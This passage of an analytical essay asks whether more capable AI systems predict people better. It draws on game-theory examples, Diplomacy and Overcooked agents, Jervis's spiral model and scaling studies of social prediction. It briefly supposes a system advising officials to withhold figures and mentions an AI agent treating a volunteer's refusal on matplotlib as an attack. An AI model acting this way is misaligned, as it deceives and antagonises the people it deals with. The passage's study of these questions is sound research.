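Hanania's readers replied that a system could kill people or threaten to, for instance with an engineered virus, instead of winning through politics, and that this wouldn't take a sophisticated model of society. Another reader compared the problem to driving from Los Angeles to New York, which a driver can do by watching nearby cars and correcting course, without predicting what thousands of other drivers will do. In his follow-up, Hanania accepted that these replies had defeated one of his objections, and that complexity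 theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the issue.

The reply about force is a good reason not to treat unpredictable politics as protection against a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes politics more predictable. A system that avoids politics because it can't predict people would fit Hanania's view. The driving example challenges him more, because it suggests that a system could accomplish a lot with short forecasts and frequent corrections, as long as its mistakes were small enough to correct. Some mistakes may be too large for that. For example, a finance office that offends the whole village in August may not get a second try.

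### People face these limits too

The main objection to this view is that people's predictions are limited too, so an AI system could fall far short of perfect prediction and still predict people better than any person can. Charles's teachers couldn't have foreseen the basement either, and Lundberg and colleagues apply their account to human experts as well as algorithms.

The argument from irreducible uncertainty doesn't answer this objection. Such uncertainty limits how accurate anyone can be, and so how far ahead a system can get, but it gives people no advantage over the system. Even a small lead may be enough because, as Grace points out, the value of a skill in a contest depends on whether it is better than the opponent's. A campaign that is slightly better than its rival at guessing which voters are undecided could win a close election while being wrong about most of them.

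Reflexivity gives human forecasters no advantage over AI systems. A popular AI system may provoke a stronger reaction than a local reporter because more people hear its forecasts, but so may a famous pollster. Human or AI forecasters can avoid the effects of publication by keeping a forecast private, although acting on it may still change what people do.

The argument from local knowledge still holds, because some people know things the system doesn't. The head teacher who knows about the two new families can forecast next year's enrolment better than a far more intelligent system without that information. She may lose this advantage if the school starts using the system to handle its email, since the system will probably then have the same information. The skills Scott described should be harder to acquire this way, because the people who have them can't easily write them down.

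### Where gains should level off

If this view is right, social prediction will improve with capability for a while and then level off. It should level off soonest for individual lives, because accidents like the one that affected Charles's grades partly cancel out in a large group. If the accidents are independent, the error they cause in the average of 100 children is a tenth as large as for one child. Prediction should also level off early in local settings, where people record less of what matters, and for new events, where nobody has yet seen how people react. A pandemic is both new and shared, so its effects wouldn't cancel out across a group.

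Researchers could test this view by giving an older and a newer system the same records, then giving both better records. If the view is right, the better records should improve both systems' predictions by more than the newer system's lead over the older one on the original records. If newer systems scored far above 0.2 when predicting grades from the original Fragile Families data, much of what looked like a limit in 2017 would have been learning error.

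## The view that treating people as adversaries or obstacles causes misjudgement at any level of capability

An AI system with good records and plenty of computing power can still misjudge people if it starts from a wrong idea of what they want. To choose an action, it predicts how people will respond to each option and picks the one with the best predicted result. If the predictions are wrong, that option may be a bad one. More computing power lets the system search its options more thoroughly, which makes it more likely to find and choose a bad option that it wrongly predicts will turn out best.

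Treating people as adversaries or obstacles is the clearest case, but the argument applies to any mistaken model of people or institutions that the system doesn't revise.

### Splitting ten units

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer receives a sum of money, here 10 units, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share, and if not, both get nothing. The acceptance rates below are invented.

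| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 40% | 8 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 65% | 7 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 90% | 6 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |

A proposer who assumes the responder is purely self-interested expects them to accept any offer above zero, because one unit is better than none. The proposer therefore offers 1 and earns 1.8 on average. This mistake is close to treating the responder as an obstacle, because it ignores their sense of fairness.

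A proposer who treats the other player as an adversary might expect a rival who cares only about coming out ahead. Such a rival would refuse any offer below half, because a refusal leaves both players equal at zero. The proposer therefore offers 5, assuming the rival will accept an equal split, and earns 5. A proposer who knew the real acceptance rates would offer 4 and earn 5.4 on average.

Picking an offer from the table at random would earn 3.99 on average, more than twice what the first proposer earns by optimizing. A system that sometimes offered 2 or 3 by mistake would also earn more than one that always optimized for the wrong model. But a proposer using the adversary model loses only 0.4 units, because the model correctly predicts that people refuse low offers, though for the wrong reason.

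Real proposers behave much like the one who knows the rates. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Even a completely selfish proposer does better by knowing that responders aren't completely selfish. In a comparison of farmers and students in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, 89% of the farmers accepted an offer of 40%. At that rate, offering 4 units out of 10 earns 5.34 on average, compared with at most 5 from an even split.

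Cooper and Dutcher (2025), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled seven papers on repeated play and found that with experience, responders became more likely to refuse low offers and to accept high ones, so they weren't learning to take whatever they could get. Larger sums may bring people somewhat closer to the self-interest model. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer refusals and slightly less generous offers when more money was at stake, though *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) reports almost no effect on offers.

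A system would still need local knowledge to choose well. *Social preferences across different populations* describes a 1991 experiment in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia. The self-interest prediction failed in all four countries, but offers varied a lot and were lowest in Israel.

### The stag hunt

The *stag hunt*, a game based on a story by Rousseau, shows when people lose out by assuming the worst. Two hunters choose at the same time between a stag and a hare. If both go for the stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, and one who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

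If the chance that the other hunter will join in is *p*, going for the stag earns 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 75%. Below that, a hunter who assumes the other won't cooperate makes the right choice, even if the other is perfectly friendly. At 90%, a hunter who makes the same assumption gives up 0.6 per hunt on average. In a single hunt with a stranger, suspicion risks the smaller loss, because it can never lose the hunter more than 1, whereas trusting a partner who never joins in loses 3.

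Over repeated hunts, trying for the stag first can earn more than always chasing hares. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be someone who always chases hares or someone who goes for the stag until let down once. Over 20 hunts, a player who always chases hares earns 60. A player who starts with the stag, and switches to hares only if the partner doesn't join in, earns 80 with the willing partner and 57 with the other, or 68.5 on average. The suspicious player, who always chases hares, earns less because doing so on the first hunt makes the willing partner give up on the stag.

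### Why planning for the worst is safe in chess

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against anyone, including an opponent who knows the strategy. This is an example of a general result for two-player zero-sum games, which *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces to John von Neumann in 1928. If the game is balanced, a strategy that is optimal against a worst-case opponent will not lose on average against any opponent. But it may not win much, even against an opponent as predictable as the one in Riemer and colleagues' test.

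The guarantee works because the opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games, one competitive and one cooperative. In the competitive game, an agent expects its human opponent to hold it to 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent makes a move that would bring both players 8 points if the human responded well, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

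A cautious player can still look for the highest result it can guarantee in games that aren't zero-sum. In the stag hunt, this is the 3 points for hunting hare, but both players could have scored more by hunting stag together. Caution doesn't lose the player anything in this way against a good opponent in a zero-sum game, because that opponent could hold the player to the guaranteed result anyway. In the ultimatum game, the worst possible responder refuses everything, so every offer guarantees the proposer zero, and planning for the worst gives the proposer no reason to prefer one offer to another.

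Self-play in cooperative games doesn't even guarantee a minimum result with new partners. Copies of a system that all learned to drive on the left would coordinate perfectly with each other but crash into people who drive on the right. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this problem remains "even with *infinite* compute and memory", because there may be any number of ways to cooperate, of which people may use only a few. For example, an agent that learned to communicate only with its own copies would almost certainly not learn English.

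### Self-play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests this. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, revealing their moves simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's, and it is hard to win without temporary allies. The game is zero-sum overall, but two players can gain together at the expense of the rest, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

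In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA only on games against itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 78% on average against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. Even in this version, another agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games, so DORA's protection against the worst case was only approximate.

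In seven-player Diplomacy, where an equal share of the score is 14.3%, DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built SearchBot by combining this human data with a search one step ahead. SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

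A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, so DORA wasn't simply weak. The low scores probably came from mismatched conventions. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so two players who both want to attack the same neighbour can fail because each expects the other to lead. Two separately trained versions of DORA had the same problem, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played against six copies of the other.

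The 2022 work by Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but penalized the agent for departing from human play. For each player *i*, the planner maximizes:

ũᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy (the probability of choosing each move), π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policy, and uᵢ is the expected score. The policy τᵢ imitates human players, and D_KL is the KL divergence of πᵢ from τᵢ. λᵢ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

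Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy chooses each move in proportion to its human probability times *e*^(expected score/λ). It chooses B 22% of the time if λ is 1, 40% of the time if λ is 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time if λ is 0.01.

The planner assumed a mixture of high and low values of λ among the players but used a very low value for its own moves, so it could plan for human habits without copying human mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions, called Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

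| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played only 50 games, too few to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is more convincing, at nearly three standard errors. BRBot was also trained to beat an imitation of human players that made more blunders than real people do, so it learned partly to exploit mistakes that people wouldn't make.

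Bakhtin and colleagues also checked how often each agent's preferred move matched the human player's in about 630 games held out of training. DORA moved further from human play as training went on, and so did an agent that started from human games but had no penalty for departing from them. More training compute made these agents worse at predicting people, which is consistent with the argument that it can. Language models also start from human data, so there is some reason to check whether long post-training has a similar effect on them. Cicero, which Meta presented later in 2022, added negotiation in English to this kind of planning.

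Diplomacy players really are rivals, so none of these agents had an adversary model in the full sense. DORA wrongly modelled all other players as if they would play like copies of itself.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem in a purely cooperative game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, where they cook onion soup and earn a shared reward of 20 points for each soup they serve. The researchers trained some agents only with other AI agents and others with a model that imitated people, based on about 16 recorded human games per kitchen layout.

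The researchers then paired 60 people with the agents, one agent per person. The agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five layouts and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, they did significantly better than the self-play agents (p = .01). These results exclude games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they wanted to see when it would break. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

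In one layout, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, and they waited for soup from it while their human partners filled the bottom one. In another, they would move around the kitchen in only one direction and kept bumping into their partners until the partners gave way. The self-play agents did less badly with people than they had in simulation because people could adapt.

A separate experiment used a planning program instead of a trained agent. The planner did well when it knew exactly how its simulated partner would behave. When its model of the partner was slightly wrong, it often got stuck in a loop and served little or nothing, even though its planning was near-optimal. This happened partly because both the planner and the partner always made the same choice in the same situation.

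Training with the human model might have helped simply by exposing agents to more varied play. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Later work suggests that variety does help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent trained to handle several conventions. In one layout, it was the only agent tested that beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner.

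Training partners have to vary in what they want as well as in how skilled they are. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with a range of score-maximizing partners adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worthless. The paper proposes training agents with partners who have their own preferences, even ones that lower the score.

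A partner can also state a preference, as in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023), which adds text and speech to Overcooked. The game remains a standard test, but it draws on a narrow range of human behaviour. *BCR-DRL* (2024), for example, still used Carroll and colleagues' human models from 2019.

### How suspicion creates hostility

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how countries that want only to be safe can become enemies. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the stag hunt as a starting point. A hunter who says he doubts the others makes them more likely to fear that he will leave the hunt, and so more likely to leave themselves, which makes it more rational for him to leave too.

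The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a country does to protect itself make other countries less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast. In Jervis's *spiral model*, the dilemma can lead each side to arm because it fears the other, see the other's response as proof of hostility, and arm again.

An adversary model can also leave out options, as in a British army memorandum of 1903 that Jervis quotes. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, Britain would gain. If Russia alone did, Russia would gain, and if both did, Britain would have spent money and be no better off. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

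In the school example, a system that models the councillors as adversaries could advise the finance office to withhold its figures. The councillors would then have a reason to distrust the figures and would formally demand the documents. The system would treat the demand as confirmation of its model, and its predictions of hostility would be accurate from then on. More data from this dispute would only make the system more confident, even though its own advice started the conflict.

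Some conflicts don't begin with a misunderstanding. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, says the first question about most foreign policy disputes is whether hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He accepts that a belligerent policy is sometimes right, as with Hitler, but says people should be suspicious of this argument because leaders have used it so often.

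A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts the spiral model with the *deterrence model*, in which conciliation encourages an aggressor. The two models call for opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one can make matters worse. Understanding the other side may not be enough to avoid a spiral. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticizes Jervis for not spelling out what a spiral consists of, and describes one type in which a country knowingly threatens others to protect itself. A better social model would help that country predict the response, but it might still have no safer option.

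### When suspicion pays

Some people are adversaries. Someone who sends a company a forged invoice gains what the company loses. An attacker looks for the weakest point in a computer network, so the people defending it are right to plan for the worst. A buyer who reveals the most she would pay will probably end up paying it. But the buyer and seller usually both want a deal, so bargaining over a price isn't zero-sum.

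An AI system can recommend caution while believing that most people are honest. Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent and would cost a company £50,000, while checking a request costs £10 and catches the fraud. Without checks, the company loses £50 per request on average, so a system that models people accurately would recommend checking every request, and doing so politely, because 999 senders in 1,000 are honest.

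Suspicion is most useful when misplaced trust would be ruinous. If hunting the stag alone meant losing 100 units instead of earning nothing, a hunter would need to be more than 99% sure of the partner before hunting it. Jervis uses the same reasoning to explain why Britain, protected by the sea, could be more relaxed about disturbances in Europe after the Napoleonic Wars than Austria, which had strong neighbours and less time to react. In the ultimatum game, too, offering 5 instead of 4 gives up only one unit to guard against rejection, and it is the best choice if fewer than 83% of people would accept 4.

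A capable system might also notice that its model is wrong and drop it. Suppose a proposer is 95% sure that responders are purely self-interested and would refuse an offer of 1 only 2% of the time, by mistake. It gives a 5% chance to the alternative, the table of acceptance rates, where people refuse that offer 80% of the time. After two refusals, its confidence in the self-interest model falls to about 1%. Diplomacy and Overcooked agents that trained only with other AI agents couldn't correct their models this way during training, because they didn't meet people until it was over.

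This reply works well where mistakes are easy to see, but it is weaker when a system sees someone as an adversary and can explain away their friendly behaviour. Suppose the finance office's system thinks a hostile councillor would be as likely to propose a merger to cause delay as a friendly one would be to propose it as a compromise. It then can't use the proposal to judge whether the councillor is hostile. A more capable system might test the two explanations, for example by sharing the figures and watching what she does, but it might also get better at inventing hostile explanations. Greater capability therefore helps only if the system uses it to question its model of people as well as to plan with that model.

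### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six points:

1. On scale, the first view expects more capable systems to keep getting better at predicting people, while the second expects the gains to level off.
2. The first view expects good predictions of what real people say and do in new situations, and the second expects poor ones where accidents or unrecorded facts matter.
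3. The first view expects systems to learn how people actually think, whereas the third warns that they may keep a wrong model, such as the assumption that people are rational.
4. In simulated crises, including nuclear ones, the third view expects systems to see too much hostility, and the first expects this to fade as capability grows.
5. The second view expects institutions to be hard to predict from text alone, while the first expects capable systems to work out how they operate.
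6. Among real people, the first view expects capable agents to handle refusals sensibly, and the third expects some to treat them as attacks, a question raised by one agent's dispute with a volunteer on the software project matplotlib.

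## Does prediction of people improve with scale and general ability?

On most measured tasks, language models get better at predicting people as developers train them with more compute. The gains are uneven, and some of the training that turns a base model into an assistant reduces them. The most direct evidence comes from Ziems and colleagues, who measured how steadily prediction improves with compute and whether the models with the best general benchmark scores also predict people best.

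### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Training large models over and over at different sizes would cost too much, so Ziems and colleagues worked in two stages. They began with 85 fairly small models that share one architecture and learned from the same web text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each. Any given amount of compute can go into a larger model or into more text, and the researchers took the best balance of the two at each level. They describe the trend with this equation:

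log(loss) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

The slope β is negative when loss falls as compute grows. If it were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. The researchers fitted the trend to three kinds of prediction.

| Data | What the model predicts | Fit of loss to compute (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a group's answers divide | 0.85 |
| Psych-101 | A participant's next choice in an experiment | 0.97 |
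| Americans' Changing Lives | A person's answer in 2019, from earlier answers | 0.88 |

Seven characteristics, including country, age, education and religiosity, define each group in the World Values Survey data, and the loss is the KL divergence from the group's real answers. Psych-101 consists of written transcripts of psychology experiments. Nearly half are *bandit* tasks, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. Americans' Changing Lives interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. A model might predict how often someone phoned friends and neighbours in 2019 from their answers in each earlier interview.

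These r² values measure how closely loss follows the trend line, not how fast it falls. Still, these models learned from web text how to predict survey answers and choices in experiments, although nobody trained them to do so. Andreas's argument about inferring authors would lead one to expect this.

Loss is hard to interpret on its own, so the second stage links it to accuracy. Ziems and colleagues tested 35 base models from various developers, with up to 70 billion parameters, and compared their loss with their accuracy. In one bandit experiment, the best model predicted 72% of choices correctly. The researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times more compute.

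The study tested only base models, the largest of which was Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It included no frontier or reasoning models. It therefore measures the effect of pretraining alone and can't show how well today's assistants predict people.

### Canada, Pakistan and Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues also compared each released model's combined benchmark score with its error on the World Values Survey. The score explained 60% of the variation between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A model that beats another at general knowledge and reasoning will probably also predict Canadian opinion better, but benchmark scores barely indicate which model will better predict Pakistani opinion.

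The researchers think the training text explains why the link between general ability and accurate prediction is stronger for some countries than for others. In a sample of a billion tokens, they counted mentions of ten large cities in each country and found 27,107 for Canada, 3,627 for Pakistan and 761 for Myanmar. Countries with more mentions tended to have a stronger link, with a rank correlation of 0.8. But the published counts cover only eight places, and the link is slightly weaker for Pakistan than for Myanmar, even though Pakistan has nearly five times as many mentions. The amount of text is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

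Among the 85 controlled models, however, the error for Myanmar fell steadily as compute grew, with an r² of 0.9. In these models, more compute always meant more of the same web text or a larger model to learn from it. The released models differ in what their developers trained them on, and a developer can raise a model's benchmark scores with extra mathematics and textbook-style material that never mentions Myanmar. General ability can therefore improve without better knowledge of a particular population, even if both tend to grow with compute.

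The kind of ability matters as well. Accuracy in predicting Canadian opinion correlated most strongly with scores on two tests of common sense. The correlation was 0.78 for Winograd, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and 0.73 for HellaSwag, which asks what is likely to happen next. The correlation with programming was only 0.38. In the bandit experiment, the strongest correlation was with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 0.80.

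The results for Americans' Changing Lives are harder to trust. Ziems and colleagues report that the combined benchmark score explains 60% of the variation in loss, which implies a correlation of about 0.77. But they also report that no single benchmark has a correlation with loss stronger than 0.43. Since the combined score captures 62% of the variation across the benchmarks, its correlation with loss could then be at most about 0.55. Either the two results come from different sets of models or one of them is wrong.

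### Stretching the trend lines

Some of the study's most striking claims are extrapolations. The best released model had a KL divergence of 0.48 for Myanmar, about as bad as forecasting a 97/3 split for a village that really divides 70/30 over its school. Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error would approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They get this from the slope of the Myanmar trend, which is −0.25:

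10^(0.48 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 83

This calculation assumes that the error falls by 0.25 every time compute grows tenfold. The equation they fit is a power law, however, and in a power law a slope of −0.25 means that each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56. With 83 times the compute, the error would then be:

0.48 × 83^−0.25 ≈ 0.16

That is like forecasting 90/10 for the village, which is much better than 97/3 but still far from correct. Cutting the error to a tenth of its starting value would take 10,000 times the compute.

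The paper calls its trends "log-linear", including in the caption of the Myanmar graph, but people use that term for both straight lines and power laws. A straight line can't hold for long here, because it would put the error below zero just past the 83-fold point, and KL divergence is never negative. The power law is the safer reading. It still predicts that error for Myanmar would fall by two-thirds, so the qualitative claim still holds.

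Forecasting people's later lives improves much more slowly. The best released model, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65% of the 2019 answers right. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times the compute, because the loss would have to fall from about 0.9 to 0.54. They also expect accuracy to level off at 77%.

That ceiling seems to come from extending a straight line until the loss reaches zero. If cutting the loss by 0.36 raises accuracy by five points, then cutting it by 0.9 raises accuracy by about 12.5. But at zero loss the model would give every real answer a probability of 100%, and its accuracy would also be 100%, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way to zero. In practice the loss would probably never get close to zero, because some people change their habits for reasons that no earlier interview could have recorded, as the Fragile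 Families Challenge found for teenagers.

The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the measured range. Yi 1.5 34B was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 7,000 times more than the largest of the 85 controlled models used. A thousandfold increase on that would be about seven million times beyond the range in which the trend was measured. Ziems and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a similar trend correctly predicted a model's loss 300 times beyond the fitted range, and they ask readers to treat their estimates as rough magnitudes. Treating the 40-fold and 83-fold estimates that way is reasonable only if the trend has already held from the small models up to the released ones.

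### Experiments where scale doesn't help

For at least a third of the behavioural tasks, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve performance. One is a bandit task in which the payouts are correlated, so a participant can learn about one option by trying another. Loss on this task didn't fall as compute grew. On seven other tasks, a model's loss predicted its accuracy poorly, with an r² below 0.3.

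In four of those seven tasks, loss still followed compute closely (r² of 0.80 or more). Larger models gave better probabilities to the choices people made, which helps in simulating a whole group even when it doesn't produce more correct guesses.

The weak results come from several branches of psychology. Prediction improves greatly with scale on some bandit tasks and hardly at all on others. The tasks where it improves greatly have payouts that are independent of each other and stay the same over time, and a model can track those much as people do. Scale helps less in experiments on how people keep old skills while learning new ones, or on how their attitudes to risk affect their choices between gambles. It also helps less when the participants are unusual, as in a study of people with amnesia.

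The models may have been too small to learn a task from the transcript they were given. To check, Ziems and colleagues *fine-tuned* seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101, meaning that they trained the models further on the experiments themselves, and then tested them on participants left out of the training data. The test covered five of the weakest tasks and two on which scale had already helped.

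Even after fine-tuning, larger models did significantly better than smaller ones on only one of the five hard tasks, and no better on the other four. The task that improved measured whether people who are impatient for money also explore less. Ziems and colleagues infer that the models had previously been unfamiliar with the kind of people who took part. The amount of training data doesn't explain the lack of improvement on the other four, because the largest fine-tuned models significantly outperformed the smallest on the two easier tasks.

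This is some of the best evidence that social prediction has limits, because researchers recorded the choices in full. But 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. Flat scores from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters make a sudden improvement at 800 billion less likely, but they don't rule it out. On one of the four tasks, the scores also varied so erratically with size that the researchers declined to interpret them.

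### SimBench and diminishing returns

Larger models and assistants appear in a second study. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets covering opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and risky choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. They asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers would divide, and scored each forecast against the alternative of guessing that every option is equally popular:

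score = 100 × (1 − the forecast's distance from the real answers ÷ an even split's distance from the real answers)

The distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares. If the village divides 70/30, an even split is 20 percentage points off. A forecast of 60/40 is 10 points off and scores 50. A forecast of 95/5 is 25 points off and scores −25, even though it gets the most common answer right. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset, so that questions with nearly even answers don't produce extreme scores.)

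Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest, with 40.8 out of 100. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than assuming an even split. Newer models may well have passed 40.8.

Scores rose log-linearly with model size, so each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of points. Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters would therefore add about as much as going from 7 to 70 billion, but would cost far more. Among the Qwen2.5 models, going from 32 to 72 billion parameters raised the assistant version's score from 23.8 to 27.6 and the base version's from 12.3 to 13.3.

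Hu and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, which is accurate per unit of compute. But on a log-linear trend, prediction still improves steadily each year if developers keep multiplying their compute, as they have for years. That result is consistent with both the optimists' and the sceptics' views. A clear bend in the curve would help decide between them, but neither SimBench nor the scaling study has found one for prediction as a whole.

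SimBench's results agree with the scaling study's about which abilities matter. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic knowledge test, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. With so few models, the exact figures could easily change. Even so, the lower correlation with mathematics supports Bostrom's critics, who doubted that strength in one skill necessarily brings strength in another.

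The scores also varied widely by subject. Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They did very badly at predicting how people would rate jokes or answer questions about manipulating others and believing in conspiracies, often worse than if they had predicted an even split among the answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages models from adopting views an assistant shouldn't hold. That may explain the results on conspiracy theories, but it doesn't obviously explain the results on jokes.

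Describing a group to the model tended to lower the score. The drop was about 1 point for groups defined by gender or age, 5 for political affiliation and 10 for how religious people are. Hu and colleagues chose the questions because groups differ on them, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. A party strategist, though, is interested in the questions on which groups differ.

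### What post-training adds and removes

On SimBench, assistant models usually scored higher than the base models they were built from, at least above 10 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their assistant versions and found that the effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed about a question. When nearly everyone gave the same answer, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the base models scored higher.

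The two performed equally well when disagreement was about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (people are evenly divided). For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76/24. The village's 70/30 split is slightly more even, so a base model would tend to do better there.

The explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different behavior. Pretraining heavily penalizes a base model for giving a low probability to something that people do write, so the model learns to give minority answers some probability. Post-training rewards an assistant for producing a response that raters like. Sometimes producing the second-best response earns no extra reward, so the assistant learns to concentrate on a single answer. Hu and colleagues estimate that this narrowing lowers performance by about 1.7 points on average, while post-training directly improves it by about 6.5 points,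 probably because the model follows instructions better.

Part of that benefit may come from how the researchers obtained the answers. The assistants wrote out percentages, whereas for the base models the researchers read off the probability of each option. They found that assistants do better when they write out percentages, so each kind of model got the method that suited it. But the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of being able to answer in percentages.

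*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a different test. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. The model reads the transcript of one person's session and gives a probability to each choice they made, rather than forecasting how a group will divide. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three model families.

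The differences were modest. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. Turning a base model into an assistant made its predictions worse by 0.11 on average, and training it to reason made them worse by 0.14. Overconfidence can't be the only cause, because a model that was only overconfident would still pick the right answer as often as before, and these models picked it less often.

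Both studies can be right. Predicting the next key press in a transcript means continuing a text, which is what a base model learns to do. Predicting survey answers from a one-line description of a group, such as Nigerians or older women, depends more on understanding the request. A researcher might therefore prefer a base model when they have detailed records of a person's behaviour, and an assistant when they have only a description of a group.

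Binz and colleagues also followed one family, Qwen, through several generations. The base models kept getting better at predicting people, but turning them into assistants reduced that ability by a growing amount, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Assistants have therefore retained less and less of their base models' ability to predict people. This doesn't prove that the newest assistants predict people worse than older ones did, because each gap is relative to a base model that had itself improved.

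Telling the model about the participant made almost no difference. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses in the form of a short interview, and the effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. It was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Researchers usually build synthetic respondents from profiles like these. The profiles may still help match the average of a large group, but these results give little sign that they help predict a particular person.

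### More reasoning doesn't help much

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers have used this method to make large gains in mathematics and programming. One might expect it to improve predictions about people too, since working out why a councillor asked about bus costs also seems to require thought.

So far, extra reasoning has mostly not improved models' predictions of people. When Hu and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason, its score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.8 with low reasoning effort and 29.0 with high. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by about 1.4 points.

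In two studies, newer models and reasoning also did little to improve predictions of people. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested whether models could predict where people click first on a web page. GPT-5.2 with reasoning produced rankings of the possible targets that matched people's clicks only slightly better than those of GPT-4.1 without reasoning (an average agreement of 0.30 against 0.27), and the difference wasn't significant. In one case GPT-5.2 predicted a few clicks by people who had misunderstood a label, which GPT-4.1 had missed, but in other cases it repeated GPT-4.1's errors more strongly. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tested how well Qwen3 models of several sizes simulate users with long histories, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking brought little or no consistent gain, and sometimes made the results worse.

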